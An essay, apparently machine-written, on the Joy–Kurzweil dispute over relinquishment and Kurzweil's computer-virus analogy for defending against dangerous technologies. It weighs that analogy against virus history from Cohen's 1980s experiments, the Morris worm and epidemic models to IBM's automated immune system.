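# The computer-virus analogy for managing AI risk through defences built alongside the danger

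## 2000–2006: Joy's warning and Kurzweil's reply

The computer-virus analogy is an argument that people can live with a dangerous technology if they build defences against it as the danger grows. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil observed that computer viruses had done little damage compared with the benefits of computers, because programmers had developed defences alongside the viruses. He added that nobody had needed to give up computers, and concluded that people could handle deadlier technologies, such as engineered germs and self-copying machines, in much the same way.

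A computer virus is a program that copies itself by attaching to other programs or files. People in this debate often use the word for any self-copying malicious software, including worms, which spread over a network by themselves and need no host file. Many of these programs get in through a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets an outsider make it do something its owner did not intend. The software's maker can fix the flaw with a patch, which is a change to the program, but the patch protects only the machines where it is installed.

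Kurzweil used the analogy in a dispute with the computer scientist Bill Joy. Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) called for relinquishment, which means deliberately giving up research in a field too dangerous to pursue. Joy feared an irreversible failure, such as human extinction or permanent loss of control, after which nobody could apply the lesson. Kurzweil wanted concurrent defence, in which people develop protection at the same time as the threat and keep using the technology.

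### Joy's case for giving up research

Joy was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology, because he had cofounded Sun Microsystems, written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and helped create the Java programming language. He dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met Kurzweil at a conference and got part of the manuscript of Kurzweil's next book. It described a future in which people become nearly immortal by merging with their machines. Joy thought Kurzweil understated the chance of a bad outcome, and he explained why in *Wired* in April 2000.

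Joy feared genetics, nanotechnology (building devices atom by atom) and robotics because their products could all copy themselves. A single engineered germ or microscopic robot can become many, whereas a bomb goes off only once. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes had tended to need large facilities. The new technologies would need little besides knowledge, and companies were developing them for profit in the open market, so a small group or one disturbed person might someday release a plague. Disaster might also come by accident. In the "gray goo" scenario, tiny replicating machines escape from a laboratory and consume or crowd out living things.

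Joy also raised the computer case, six months before Kurzweil did. He had worked on computer networks for about 25 years and knew that wherever machines exchange messages, something can start copying itself out of control. He considered this a nuisance on a network, where at worst it disables a machine or takes down a network or service. He used it as a contrast, because runaway copying in the three new fields would cause damage in the physical world.

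Joy and Kurzweil agreed that computer viruses were only a nuisance, but they disagreed about why. Joy thought the harm was small because the copying happened on computers, where a program that kept copying itself only filled a disk. Kurzweil thought it was small because people had fought the viruses. If Joy was right, we can learn very little about germs from the history of computer viruses.

Joy had also considered defence before he settled on relinquishment. He discussed the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles, and quoted the writer Arthur C. Clarke's verdict that a national umbrella of that kind was nonsense. He then turned to a proposal by Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* had introduced him to nanotechnology, for a shield of microscopic machines that would act as an immune system for the living world. Joy objected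 that such a shield could develop the equivalent of an autoimmune disease and attack what it was supposed to protect. He also claimed, with little argument, that in all three fields nobody could build the shields in the time available, and that the side effects of developing them would be at least as dangerous as the original threat.

Joy saw relinquishment as the remaining option, and he cited a precedent. The United States had unilaterally given up developing biological weapons, and treaties on biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. Joy admitted that policing the new fields would be harder, because their commercial and military work is hard to separate. Inspectors would have to examine private companies on an unprecedented scale, sacrificing some privacy and trade secrets, and scientists would have to be willing to blow the whistle on colleagues. He thought this was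 worthwhile, because a society that does the right thing "only at last" may find it has lost the chance.

### Kurzweil's reply, and how it shifted

Kurzweil published his reply in *Interactive Week* on 23 October 2000. He took the dangers seriously, and noted that in public debates he usually ended up defending Joy against people who thought such technologies impossible or centuries away. But he objected to Joy's remedy of halting whole fields. He argued that this would mean telling people with cancer that researchers had cancelled their treatments because somebody might misuse the same techniques, and that it would be ruinous for any company or country that tried it in a competitive economy. He also argued that it would fail, because the work would continue underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise.

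Kurzweil then offered the computer virus as a test case that could give "a small measure of comfort". When viruses first appeared, people feared that more sophisticated ones would destroy the networks they spread through. That had not happened, and he credited what he called an immune system, the loose collection of firms, researchers and programs that detect new malicious software and distribute fixes. Viruses still caused occasional damage, but he put it at "much less than one-tenth of 1 percent" of the benefit people drew from computers and communication links.

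Kurzweil repeated the argument for years, often in the same sentences but with small changes. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), a discussion printed in *Partisan Review*, he granted that half of the early prediction had come true, since viruses had become more and more sophisticated, but said the defences had kept pace. He also added a point missing from the 2000 version, that no one would suggest shutting down the Internet because of viruses. In April 2003 he took the argument to the Committee on Science of the US House of Representatives, which was considering a bill on nanotechnology research. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, Kurzweil (2003) described the danger from malicious software as being at "a nuisance level" and the defensive technologies as a step ahead of the offensive ones. He argued that Joy's essay was so alarming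 because it imagined future weapons let loose on the unprepared world of the present, when the defences would have grown too.

By March 2006 the wording was a little more guarded. In *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses*, Kurzweil (2006) wrote that the danger from malicious software was "mostly" at a nuisance level, and that the battle against it would never end. In 2003 he had wanted defences kept one or more steps ahead of destructive technologies, but he now added in brackets that they might be "no more than a quick step behind". A delay that disrupts some companies for a week when the threat is a computer virus could do far more harm when the threat is a replicator that kills people, and he did not discuss this difference.

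Kurzweil's figure for the damage also changed. *How We Can Manage Our Way Through the Intertwined Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2006), a lecture given in July 2005 and printed the next year, acknowledged billions of dollars of damage and put the benefits of electronic communication at hundreds of times as much. That would make the damage between a tenth of 1 percent and 1 percent of the benefit, whereas he had earlier put it at much less than a tenth of 1 percent. He showed no calculation for either figure. Both seem to be rough impressions expressed as numbers, and the costs of particular outbreaks are a better guide to the damage.

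### Five claims in one

Kurzweil usually presents the analogy in a paragraph or two. It contains at least five claims, and a person could accept some and reject others.

1. **Viruses stayed a nuisance.** Kurzweil meant that total damage was small beside total benefit, and also that the network survived. In the lecture he went as far as saying that nobody had taken the Internet down "for even a few seconds". The claim about survival matters more for deadlier technologies, because a ratio of totals cannot show how close the worst outbreak came to being much worse.

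2. **Defences were the reason.** This is a claim about cause, and a low damage figure does not establish it. Perhaps viruses were mild because software could not do much physical harm, as Joy supposed, or because the people who wrote them had no wish to do more. To support Kurzweil, one would have to find attacks that were heading for disaster until somebody stopped them.

3. **Defences kept pace.** In the lecture Kurzweil gave a speed: a response to a clever new virus was in place within hours or days. Whether that is fast enough depends on how long the attack takes to spread.

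4. **No ban was needed.** Nobody proposed abolishing computers, and that much is hard to dispute. It is weaker evidence against relinquishment than it looks, though. People keep a technology when its benefits are enormous and its harms are bearable, so the fact that they kept this one mostly repeats the claim that viruses were a nuisance.

5. **The same will hold for deadlier technologies.** Here the argument leaves history and makes a forecast from a single case. All of the historical claims could be true and the forecast still false. Kurzweil himself made an exception for artificial intelligence more capable than its defenders, against which he expected no purely technical defence to work.

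### Does greater danger bring a greater response?

In most versions of the argument, Kurzweil himself raised the objection that germs kill people and computer viruses usually do not, and he claimed that it strengthened his case. In the testimony he first disputed the premise slightly, since software already monitored patients in intensive care and landed aircraft. His main answer had two parts, one about attackers and one about defenders.

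Kurzweil argued that because viruses are fairly harmless, more people are willing to write and release them, and society takes a relaxed view of them. In the March 2006 essay, he wrote that the vast majority of virus authors would hold back if they thought their work would kill people. Society's response to something lethal on a large scale would also be far stronger, "hundreds of times more intense" in the 2002 version. On this argument, if a half-hearted effort had kept viruses to a nuisance, a serious effort should do at least as well against worse threats.

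The point about attackers is plausible for vandals and show-offs, who wrote viruses for fun and never wanted to hurt anyone, but not for people who do want to. Kurzweil knew this, and said in the lecture that a deadly replicator would take exquisite engineering directed at a destructive goal, and that recent history showed people would attempt such things.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 harmful viruses break out over some period. Suppose also that lethality discourages 99 percent of would-be authors, leaving 100 attempts, and that a far more intense defence cuts the share that succeed by a factor of 300. The expected number of outbreaks is then about a third, and if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one is a little under 30 percent. That would be a very good result for computer viruses but a terrible risk for a plague that could end civilisation. The example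 also generously assumes that hundreds of times more effort gives results hundreds of times better.

The harder problem is timing, because the defences Kurzweil described came after the attacks. In his testimony, his example of a stronger response was the one Americans had seen since 11 September 2001. He also told the committee that defences against computer viruses had grown through incremental responses to each new challenge, without anyone planning them as a grand project. He even thought it premature in 2003 to develop specific defences against dangerous nanotechnology, and compared this to building antivirus software before anyone had written a virus. Learning from attacks is sensible when the damage is repairable, but it requires defenders to survive the first attack and still be able to respond.

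In his March 2006 essay, Kurzweil imagined a nanotechnology attack in two phases. Self-copying robots would first spread around the globe over several weeks, using only one in every thousand trillion (10^15) of the carbon atoms in living matter, so that nobody noticed. Each robot would then multiply where it was. Growing by a factor of 10^15 takes about 50 doublings. At 100 seconds a doubling, an estimate he took from the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, the second phase would last 5,000 seconds, or 83 minutes, which he rounded to 90. Kurzweil said in the lecture that nobody could begin to design a defence at that point, so the immune system would have to be in place before such an attack became possible. He also conceded that a protective swarm spread through the living world would look just like the first phase of the attack.

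Most of the response to dangers of this sort must therefore come from foresight. Some of the evidence is encouraging. Geneticists paused part of their own research in 1975, and Kurzweil judged that the safety guidelines adopted at their Asilomar conference had worked well for over a quarter of a century. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, wrote rules for self-copying nanomachines before any existed. Defenders were also getting faster. According to the lecture, scientists had needed 15 years to sequence the genome of HIV but only 31 days to sequence that of SARS, the respiratory disease that international cooperation had helped to contain. SARS suits Kurzweil's claim rather well, because it frightened people into a serious effort and was limited enough to leave time for it.

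Kurzweil's own statements about biology, the field he considered most urgent, are evidence against this prediction. In the lecture he said that someone could "right now" release a pathogen that threatened human existence. He also described a rapid defence that he believed feasible with existing technology, which was to sequence a new virus within days and then produce a drug based on RNA interference, a method of switching genes off. Nobody was organising it. In the March 2006 essay he called for random blood monitoring to catch new pathogens early, and noted that public health authorities had proposed such a programme for many years without getting adequate funding. If greater danger reliably brought a greater response in advance, biology should have shown it, but Kurzweil was pleading for that response in the same years in which he predicted it.

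### Narrow bans and light regulation

Kurzweil accepted relinquishment "at the right level", although retellings often present the exchange as a dispute over whether to ban anything. By his account, he and Joy disagreed only about granularity, meaning how finely to draw the line between what researchers give up and what they keep.

In his 2000 reply, Kurzweil proposed restricting specific designs, and endorsed a Foresight Institute guideline under which nanotechnologists would not develop physical devices able to copy themselves in a natural environment. He also favoured a ban on self-copying devices that carry their own copying instructions. The "broadcast architecture", proposed by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, would instead require each device to fetch the instructions from a secure central server, which could withhold them. Kurzweil called such measures "fine-grained" relinquishment,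 and he also wanted regulatory oversight and computer-assisted surveillance by police. By 2006 he allowed that temporary, well-defined moratoriums might be necessary from time to time, though probably not in nanotechnology. He acknowledged that the rules would help against accidents, but that a determined adversary could redesign a device to store its own instructions.

*Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* records that Kurzweil and Joy published a joint article in the *New York Times* on 17 October 2005 against making the genome of the 1918 influenza virus public. Their position fits fine-grained relinquishment well enough, but it fits the computer-virus analogy less well. In his testimony, Kurzweil had attributed the success against computer viruses partly to the free spread of knowledge. He said that responsible programmers knew how viruses worked, and that restricting this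 knowledge would have slowed them down. With influenza, he evidently judged that the knowledge would help attackers more than defenders.

Kurzweil's other qualification is about regulation. He reminded the committee that the industry that kept computer viruses in check was unregulated and its practitioners needed no certification. In the lecture he gave this as one reason for its success. Virus writers and defenders had equal access to the tools, and a defender could release a cure without permission.

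In biotechnology, a terrorist does not submit a new germ to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, but a scientist working on the antidote must go through the agency. Existing rules and ethical standards also barred the scientist from testing defences against such agents on human subjects. Kurzweil told the committee that it was "quite clearly a race", so people could not be as confident about biotechnology as about software. He asked for faster approval, more public tolerance of necessary risk and much more money for antiviral drugs. In the lecture he compared the effort he wanted to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb.

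These remarks limit the analogy considerably, because Kurzweil thought the record against computer viruses would carry over to biology only if governments first changed the conditions under which defenders worked. The remarks are also hard to reconcile with his answer that lethal dangers would draw a more intense response. Societies tend to regulate lethal risks they take seriously, so that response might include the same rules he wanted to relax because he thought they held defenders back.

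### Another reply to Joy

Kurzweil accepted Joy's forecasts and trusted in defensive technology, but John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid distrusted the forecasts themselves. In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they accused Joy of tunnel vision, meaning that he predicted the future from a technology without considering what else would affect it. They cited Thomas Malthus, whose reasoning implied that by 2000 the human population would be 256 times larger and food production only nine times larger. The population instead grew about sixfold, and the food supply kept up. They also cited genetically modified crops, which had seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s until protesters, regulators and shoppers hindered them.

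Brown and Duguid's central point was that a replicator depends on its surroundings, which people can change. People have done this to control disease, through sanitary codes and habits such as hand washing. Computer networks have rules of conduct, and users can protect their machines or, as a last resort, disconnect them. The connections that spread a virus also spread the remedy and help investigators trace the source. Brown and Duguid did not claim that this guarantees safety, and they also worried about the harm that exaggerated fears can do. Their calm about robots was less well founded, because it was based on the machines of 2001, which could not learn in any significant way.

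They agreed with Kurzweil that people had contained computer viruses, but they gave much of the credit to ordinary users and institutions, whereas he gave it to a technological immune system. This difference affects how well we should expect other dangers to be contained. People built computer networks and can switch them off machine by machine, but germs live in human bodies and travel between them, so the nearest equivalent to disconnecting is keeping people apart.

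## 1983–1999: the first viruses and the defences that formed against them

Hobbyists were writing self-copying programs for the Apple II computer by about 1980, but the study of viruses as a danger began with Fred Cohen, a graduate student at the University of Southern California. He had the idea at a weekly security seminar on 3 November 1983, and his adviser, Len Adleman, suggested the name "virus". Cohen's early work anticipated much of the later argument. Within a few months he showed that viruses spread easily, that no defence against them could be perfect, and that imperfect defences might still be worth having.

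### Cohen's experiments

Cohen's *Experiments with Computer Viruses* (1984) describes the first test. He spent eight hours writing a virus for a shared Unix computer and hid it at the start of a new program called vd, which drew pictures of how files were organised. He offered vd to everyone through the system's bulletin board. Anyone who ran vd also ran the virus with their own permissions, so it could copy itself into their other programs. Whoever ran those programs passed it on, until it reached somebody with control of the whole machine.

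Cohen made five attacks and gained all system rights within an hour each time. The attacks took under 30 minutes on average, and the fastest took less than five. He had the administrators' consent, triggered every infection by hand and did no damage. Even people who knew about the test were infected by the virus.

He also deliberately exploited no vulnerability. The virus did only what the users who ran it had permission to do, so there was nothing to patch. In July 1984 he repeated the demonstration on a Univac computer with a military-style security policy, which stopped people from reading files above their clearance. That policy protects secrets by letting information flow only upwards. Because a virus is information, it spread from a lower security level to a higher one without breaking a rule.

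The administrators of the Unix machine responded by banning further experiments, including the extra logging that Cohen wanted for tracing viruses. He got permission to measure how users shared programs on other systems, and found that a few people accounted for most of the sharing. Administrators were among the worst risks, because they tended to try new programs as soon as someone announced them. Cohen suggested that protecting these few "social" users would slow a virus greatly.

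### A proof that no detector is perfect

Cohen (1987) proved in *Computer Viruses* that no program can always distinguish viruses from other programs. His definition of a virus included programs that spread altered copies of themselves.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose there is a perfect detector, D, which correctly classifies any program as a virus or not a virus. An attacker can then write a program that contains D and begins by running D on itself. If D classifies the program as a virus, the program infects nothing, so it is not a virus. If D classifies it as not a virus, the program infects other files, so it is a virus. D is wrong in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that it is perfect. Alan Turing had used the same kind of reasoning in 1936 to show that no general procedure can determine whether a program will ever stop running.

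Cohen's theorem rules out a detector that catches every virus and never flags a harmless program. People often summarise it as "no program can detect every virus", which is slightly too strong, because a detector that flagged every program would catch every virus, though it would be useless. The theorem still allows detectors that make a tolerable number of mistakes, as Cohen acknowledged. He pointed out that people can design a scheme to catch any particular virus and a virus to beat any particular scheme. He thought this might lead to a balance in which viruses and defences coexisted, with an outcome that was hard to predict.

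Cohen knew of one provably safe policy, which was isolation. A virus can spread only if people share information, recipients can pass it on, and computers can treat any information as a program. Ending the sharing stops the virus, but Cohen considered this unacceptable for anyone who wanted to benefit from other people's work. Joy and Kurzweil later argued about much the same choice. Most computer users kept sharing and bought antivirus software, without much discussion.

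### How antivirus software worked

The basic method was to use a scanner to search files and disks for a list of signatures, short sequences of bytes that appear in a virus and hardly ever in legitimate programs. Cohen's paper contains a toy version. His example virus marked each infected program with the line "1234567", so he wrote a replacement for the computer's "run" command that refused to start any program beginning with that line. He noted that an attacker could evade this check by changing the marker to "123456".

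Scanners needed updates because an old list of signatures gave no protection against a new virus. Antivirus companies collected new viruses, often by trading samples with one another, extracted a signature from each and sent customers a longer list. They also added heuristics, which are rules for spotting suspicious features, such as code that searches for other programs and writes to them. Heuristics could catch a virus that nobody had seen before, but they caused some false alarms. Other products recorded a checksum for each program, a number calculated from its contents, and warned the user if the number changed.

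Virus writers responded to signatures with viruses that changed their own code. Cohen had foreseen this too, and proved that no procedure can always tell whether two altered programs do the same thing. From about 1990, some viruses encrypted most of their code with a different key in each copy and varied the short routine that decrypted it, so scanners had no fixed sequence to look for. Antivirus programmers responded with emulation, in which the scanner ran the suspect program inside a simulated computer, where it could do no harm, waited for the virus to decrypt itself and then searched the exposed code for an ordinary signature. Emulation was slow, and virus writers looked for ways to delay decryption until the scanner stopped waiting, but it gave defenders back the advantage for a while because a virus has to decrypt itself to run.

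The defenders also had less to do than the number of viruses suggested, because most viruses spread little. *About the Virus Problem*, a count made at the end of 1994, listed eight PC viruses written in 1986 and 2,730 written in 1994. Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White, who studied viruses at an IBM research laboratory, had collected more than 700 by early 1992, but only 15 to 20 percent of those had appeared in a real incident among the computers they monitored. They found in *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?* that ten viruses caused 69 percent of the incidents in 1991. A scanner that recognised those ten was already useful, even though Cohen had proved that no scanner could correctly classify every possible program.

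### The Morris worm and the founding of CERT

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm on the Internet. Spafford explained in *The Internet Worm Incident* that it used flaws in the utility programs of Berkeley Unix, the system Joy had helped to write. The people who ran the Internet had a few hours to respond, far less than the months antivirus companies usually had to produce a signature.

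The Internet then had about 60,000 computers, according to *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989). The General Accounting Office, the investigative arm of the US Congress, reviewed the incident and reported in *Computer Security* (1989) that the worm infected up to 6,000 computers, or one in ten, within hours. The worm kept copying itself until the computers were too clogged to use, and it disrupted most of the country's major research centres.

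University programmers stopped the worm. By about seven o'clock on the evening after its release, people at Purdue had found and published a simple way to block the infection, and a group at Berkeley had posted patches for the flaws. Experts had cleared the worm from most sites within two days. It took up a lot of staff and computer time but did no permanent damage.

Virus Bulletin, a British trade journal, reported that John McAfee of the Computer Virus Industry Association had estimated the worm's cost at $96 million. Cornell's commission of inquiry called his report "grossly exaggerated and self-serving", and most knowledgeable observers accepted an estimate of $200,000 from Eugene Spafford of Purdue. A judge sentenced Morris to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,000 fine.

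The episode supports Kurzweil's claim about the speed of repair, since volunteers took apart an unfamiliar program and distributed a fix in about a day. It is much weaker evidence that defence kept the damage low. The worm had reached its victims before anyone had a fix, and they recovered because Morris had not written it to destroy anything. GAO concluded that, with a few changes, the worm could have caused widespread damage and exposed sensitive information.

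GAO also complained that the Internet had no focal point for security problems. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had already begun to fill that gap by setting up the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University within weeks of the worm. Its permanent staff took reports of attacks, put victims in touch with experts, pressed software makers for patches and published warnings. Other countries and companies later set up teams on the same model. CERT's records up to the mid-1990s suggest that a typical Internet computer was involved in an incident about once in 45 years. Apart from denial-of-service attacks, which overload a machine so that nobody can use it, incidents were falling relative to the size of the network.

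CERT is a good example of concurrent defence, though an attack prompted its creation. Cohen had shown what a self-copying program could do five years earlier, and the main response had been to stop his experiments.

### Who predicted disaster?

Kurzweil wrote that people had once feared viruses would destroy the networks they spread through, but he did not say who these people were. Cohen may have been among them. He compared a delayed-action virus to a disease that spreads silently for a week and then kills everyone who has it, and warned that a computer version "would likely stop most computer use for a significant period of time". GAO may also have been among them. According to *Plan Sought to Keep 'Viruses' From a Computer Network*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times in July 1989, the agency considered the Internet open to a "potentially crippling attack".

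Cohen and GAO warned about what a certain kind of program would do if somebody wrote and released it. The absence of a disaster does not show they were wrong, because it may only mean that nobody released such a program.

Other people made testable forecasts, which failed. Peter Tippett, of the antivirus company Certus, believed that every virus would multiply exponentially until it had infected about 20 percent of all computers. Kephart and White checked this against their own records. During the first three quarters of 1990, incidents in their sample had doubled roughly every 4.7 months, close to the rates that Certus and the market research firm Dataquest had published. At that rate, incidents would have increased ninefold by the end of 1991, but they increased by a factor of 2.5. The doubling time, which would be constant under exponential growth, had lengthened from 1.8 months in an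 early Certus survey to about a year.

Newspapers exaggerated the problem. Dataquest had found that 63 percent of the organisations it surveyed had encountered a virus, but the *New York Times* reported this as 63 percent of 600,000 computer users. A company with 10,000 machines is very likely to see at least one virus in a year, even if the risk to each machine is low. Kephart and White estimated that such mistakes had led the public to think the problem was about 1,000 times worse than it was.

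The best-known forecast concerned Michelangelo, a virus first found in New Zealand in early 1991. If someone started an infected computer on 6 March, the artist's birthday, the virus overwrote parts of the hard disk with random data. In the weeks before 6 March 1992, television and newspapers predicted that it would wipe hundreds of thousands of machines, and later raised the figure to millions. *Computer Viruses*, a 1995 survey of IBM's findings by White, Kephart and Chess, reported that in most places it was hard to find even one verified case of lost data. The three had estimated that about as many hard disks would fail that day from ordinary faults as from the virus.

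The Michelangelo disaster failed to happen mainly because the virus was rare, as IBM's figures had shown before the panic. The warnings led people to queue round the block for antivirus software, and some shops sold out. Reports of viruses rose to record levels because so many people were looking. These checks must have saved some disks, but they found far more viruses of other kinds. Stoned, the most common virus of the time, appeared about three times as often as Michelangelo.

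The people who made these errors often sold antivirus software. Bates (1993), in *The Real Virus Problem*, accused the antivirus industry of hiding the true extent of the problem under "a ragbag of pseudo-scientific projections", and ran his own survey of British programmers without the vendors' help. Kurzweil was right that there had been alarmists and that their forecasts had proved wrong. But this gives little support to his explanation, because a forecast can also fail when the danger was small to begin with.

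### Kephart and White's epidemic model

Kephart and White wanted to know why viruses spread so much less than Tippett expected, and borrowed a model from the study of infectious disease. Each computer is either infected or healthy. An infected computer passes the virus on at rate b, and somebody notices and removes it at rate d. A cleaned computer can catch the virus again.

If p is the share of computers that are infected, then in the simplest version, where any computer may come into contact with any other, p changes at the rate

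dp/dt = b·p·(1 − p) − d·p.

The first term is the rate of new infections. It contains 1 − p because passing a virus to a computer that already has it changes nothing. The second term is the rate of cures. The infected share stops changing when the two rates are equal, which happens at p = 0 or p = 1 − d/b. If d is greater than b, the second value is negative, which a share can't be, so the virus can only die out. The point where b equals d is the epidemic threshold.

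Suppose b is 0.2 a day, so that 100 infected computers would infect 20 others daily in a mostly healthy population. If d is 0.25, users clean 25 of those 100 each day. The number of infected machines then falls by about 5 percent a day and halves every two weeks. An outbreak of 1,000 machines would shrink to about 11 after 90 days.

If d falls to 0.1, the virus grows by about 10 percent a day at first and doubles every week. Growth slows as healthy computers become scarcer, and the infected share settles at 1 − 0.1/0.2, or half of all computers. Starting from one infected machine in a million, the virus would take a little over four months to reach half that level.

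Whether the virus dies out or infects half the world's computers depends entirely on how quickly people find it, and d does not have to be close to perfect. Solomon, a British antivirus developer, made this point in *Epidemiology and Computer Viruses* using a version of the same model. In the simulation, people installed a detector after an infection, and raising the chance of detection from 0.01 to 0.5 gave most of the benefit of a much better detector. Defenders who miss many infections can still drive a virus to extinction if they remove it faster than it spreads, which is probably the best theoretical support for Kurzweil's optimism.

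The model depends on the assumption that every infected machine eventually recovers, which suits computers rather well. The only question is then how many machines are infected at a time. A favourable value of d/b would be less reassuring if the infection destroyed its hosts, or if a few early losses were intolerable.

### What IBM measured

IBM's researchers tested these ideas by tracking viruses on several hundred thousand PCs, mostly in the United States, in organisations they believed resembled large American companies. Each time a virus got in from outside, staff recorded the date, the virus and the number of PCs it reached. Kephart and White counted each arrival as one incident, however many PCs it affected.

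In the last quarter of 1991 there was about one incident per 1,000 PCs. The 1995 paper reported roughly the same rate for well-prepared organisations, and little change in it for several years. Kephart and White also compared 1991, when antivirus software, user training and central reporting had been in place for some time, with the earlier period when the organisations were first introducing these measures.

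| | While measures were being introduced | 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Average PCs infected per incident | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Incidents that reached no more than one PC | 63% | 80% |
| Incidents that reached more than five PCs | 12% | 2.5% |
| Share of all infected PCs in those larger incidents | 59% | 19% |

This is the clearest evidence from the period that defence worked. Viruses arrived more often than before but no longer spread far inside these companies. Kephart and White concluded that their sample was below the epidemic threshold, even though the world outside was above it for many viruses. They had no comparison group without the measures, so some of the improvement may have had other causes. However, a reinterpretation of Dataquest's survey suggested about four infected PCs and diskettes per incident elsewhere. The result also came from unusually careful organisations, whereas universities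 and home users had nobody to report infections to.

### Why viruses persisted at low levels

The simple model did not explain infections outside those companies well. Successful viruses lasted for years but infected only about one computer in 1,000, or fewer. For the share 1 − d/b to be that small, d has to be at least 99.9 percent of b, or at least 0.1998 when b is 0.2. One virus might be that close to the threshold by luck, but it is very unlikely that all the successful ones were.

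In 2001, the physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani proposed an answer. *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* dropped the assumption that all computers have about the same number of contacts. On the Internet, most machines have few connections and a few have a great many. In a scale-free network, the share of machines with k connections falls off as a power of k, slowly enough that there are always some highly connected hubs. A virus that would die out among ordinary machines can survive by repeatedly reaching a hub, which infects many others before somebody cleans it.

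In a large network of this kind, they found no epidemic threshold. Even a weak virus can persist, though at a very low level. They measured a virus's strength as λ, the infection rate along each connection divided by the cure rate. In an even network where every machine has six connections, a virus dies out if λ is below 1/6, or about 0.17. In their uneven network, also with six connections on average, the infected share is approximately 2e^(−1/(3λ)). A virus with λ = 0.05 would be far below the threshold in the even network, but in the uneven one it would settle at about one machine in 400, and a virus with λ = 0.04 at about one in 2,000. A range of weak viruses would therefore persist at low levels without any coincidence.

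They also examined 814 viruses that *Virus Bulletin* had recorded between February 1996 and March 2000. Most disappeared within two months. Among the rest, the characteristic lifetime was about 14 months for viruses that infected start-up disks or documents and six to nine months for viruses that infected programs. Antivirus companies usually had a remedy on sale within days or weeks, but the viruses persisted because users did not install it. This qualifies Kurzweil's claim that a response was in place within hours or days, since most of the machines that needed the remedy did not have it by then.

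The explanation is attractive, but the evidence for it is indirect. Many of the viruses in the data spread on floppy disks, and Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani had to assume that people swapped disks in a similarly uneven pattern. IBM's researchers also suggested that growth was slow because people mostly exchange software with the same few colleagues and friends, so a virus runs out of nearby computers to infect and takes a long time to reach new groups.

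*Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, a later review by the same authors, explains that protecting machines at random fails in such an uneven network, even if an unrealistically high number are protected, because too many hubs remain exposed. Protecting the hubs first works much better. Cohen had reached a similar conclusion in 1984, when he noticed that much of the sharing went through a few social users.

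### How much credit does defence deserve?

Neither Joy's explanation for the low damage nor Kurzweil's fits this record very well. White and colleagues sold antivirus software and would have liked to credit it, but they concluded that it had not caused the major changes in the worldwide prevalence of viruses. All the common viruses were old, and even outdated scanners could detect them, so if scanners had been responsible, all these viruses should have declined. But viruses that infected program files almost disappeared after 1991, while boot viruses, which hide in the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts, grew to nearly 90 percent of incidents by mid-1995.

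The researchers traced the difference to Microsoft Windows. A typical file virus stopped Windows from starting, so the owner had to get rid of it, even without knowing it was there. A typical boot virus did not interfere with Windows, so it spread unnoticed. Microsoft had not planned this as a defence. Changes in hardware had similar effects. Stoned, which had begun on 5.25-inch disks, could infect only the disk in a computer's first floppy drive, so it declined as people bought machines with 3.5-inch drives.

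Both kinds of explanation have been offered for the decline of Brain, one of the first PC viruses, which labelled every infected disk "(c) Brain". Solomon thought it had nearly died out because users learned what the label meant. White and colleagues thought it had declined because it could not infect hard disks and most people had stopped starting their computers from floppies. Both changes would have slowed its spread, but no one kept good enough records at the time to show how much each contributed.

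The IBM finding explains why some viruses rose while others fell. In the epidemic model, every scanner that finds a virus raises d, so there would surely have been more infections without antivirus software, but these data can't show how many more.

It is more plausible that defenders kept up partly because viruses travelled slowly. White and colleagues found that a virus took months or years to become widespread, because someone had to carry a disk from one machine to another. This gave a company time to obtain a sample, write a signature and post customers an update on disk. The program that Morris sent over the network spread too fast for anyone to keep up.

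Payloads mattered at least as much to the cost. Stoned displayed a message on about one start-up in eight, and Form, which became the most common virus in the world, made the keys click faintly on the 18th of each month. Common viruses tended to be mild because a virus that wrecks a machine immediately is noticed and removed sooner. As Cohen had pointed out, this does not protect anyone against a virus that delays its damage. Michelangelo was one such virus, but it was fortunately rare. CIH was another, and on 26 April 1999 it wiped the hard disks of infected computers and, on some models, the chip they needed to start. Other virus writers could have written something similar but mostly chose not to, and the antivirus industry cannot be credited with their restraint.

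### IBM's automated immune system

White and colleagues expected the slow pace to end. In 1995 they warned that viruses could spread very quickly over networks, and that defences would probably have to respond faster than people could. IBM was already working on a system to do this. Its researchers called it an immune system for cyberspace, several years before Kurzweil used the phrase for the whole antivirus effort.

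One part of the idea was a "kill signal". When a computer found a virus, it would alert the machines it had recently been in contact with so that they could check themselves and warn others, which would send the warning along the same paths as the virus. Stanford University's account of the proposal compares the kill signal to the signals that human cells use to stop an infection from spreading.

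The other part automated the work of a virus analyst. A program on a customer's PC monitored it for suspicious behaviour and sent a copy of any suspect file to a central laboratory. Computers there ran the file in isolation beside decoy programs for the virus to infect. The system compared several infected decoys to identify the virus's bytes, then chose a signature that was unlikely to occur in legitimate software. It tested the signature and a removal method, and sent both to the customer and eventually to everyone else. IBM licensed the technology to the antivirus company Symantec in 1998.

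This would have made the response much faster than days or weeks, but it still needed a first victim and a sample, and the update had to reach other machines before the virus did. In March 1999 the Melissa virus, which hid in Word documents, began e-mailing itself to the first 50 entries in each victim's address book. It spread around the world over a weekend, when many users still updated their antivirus software once a month.

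## 2001–2008: worms that spread faster than people could respond

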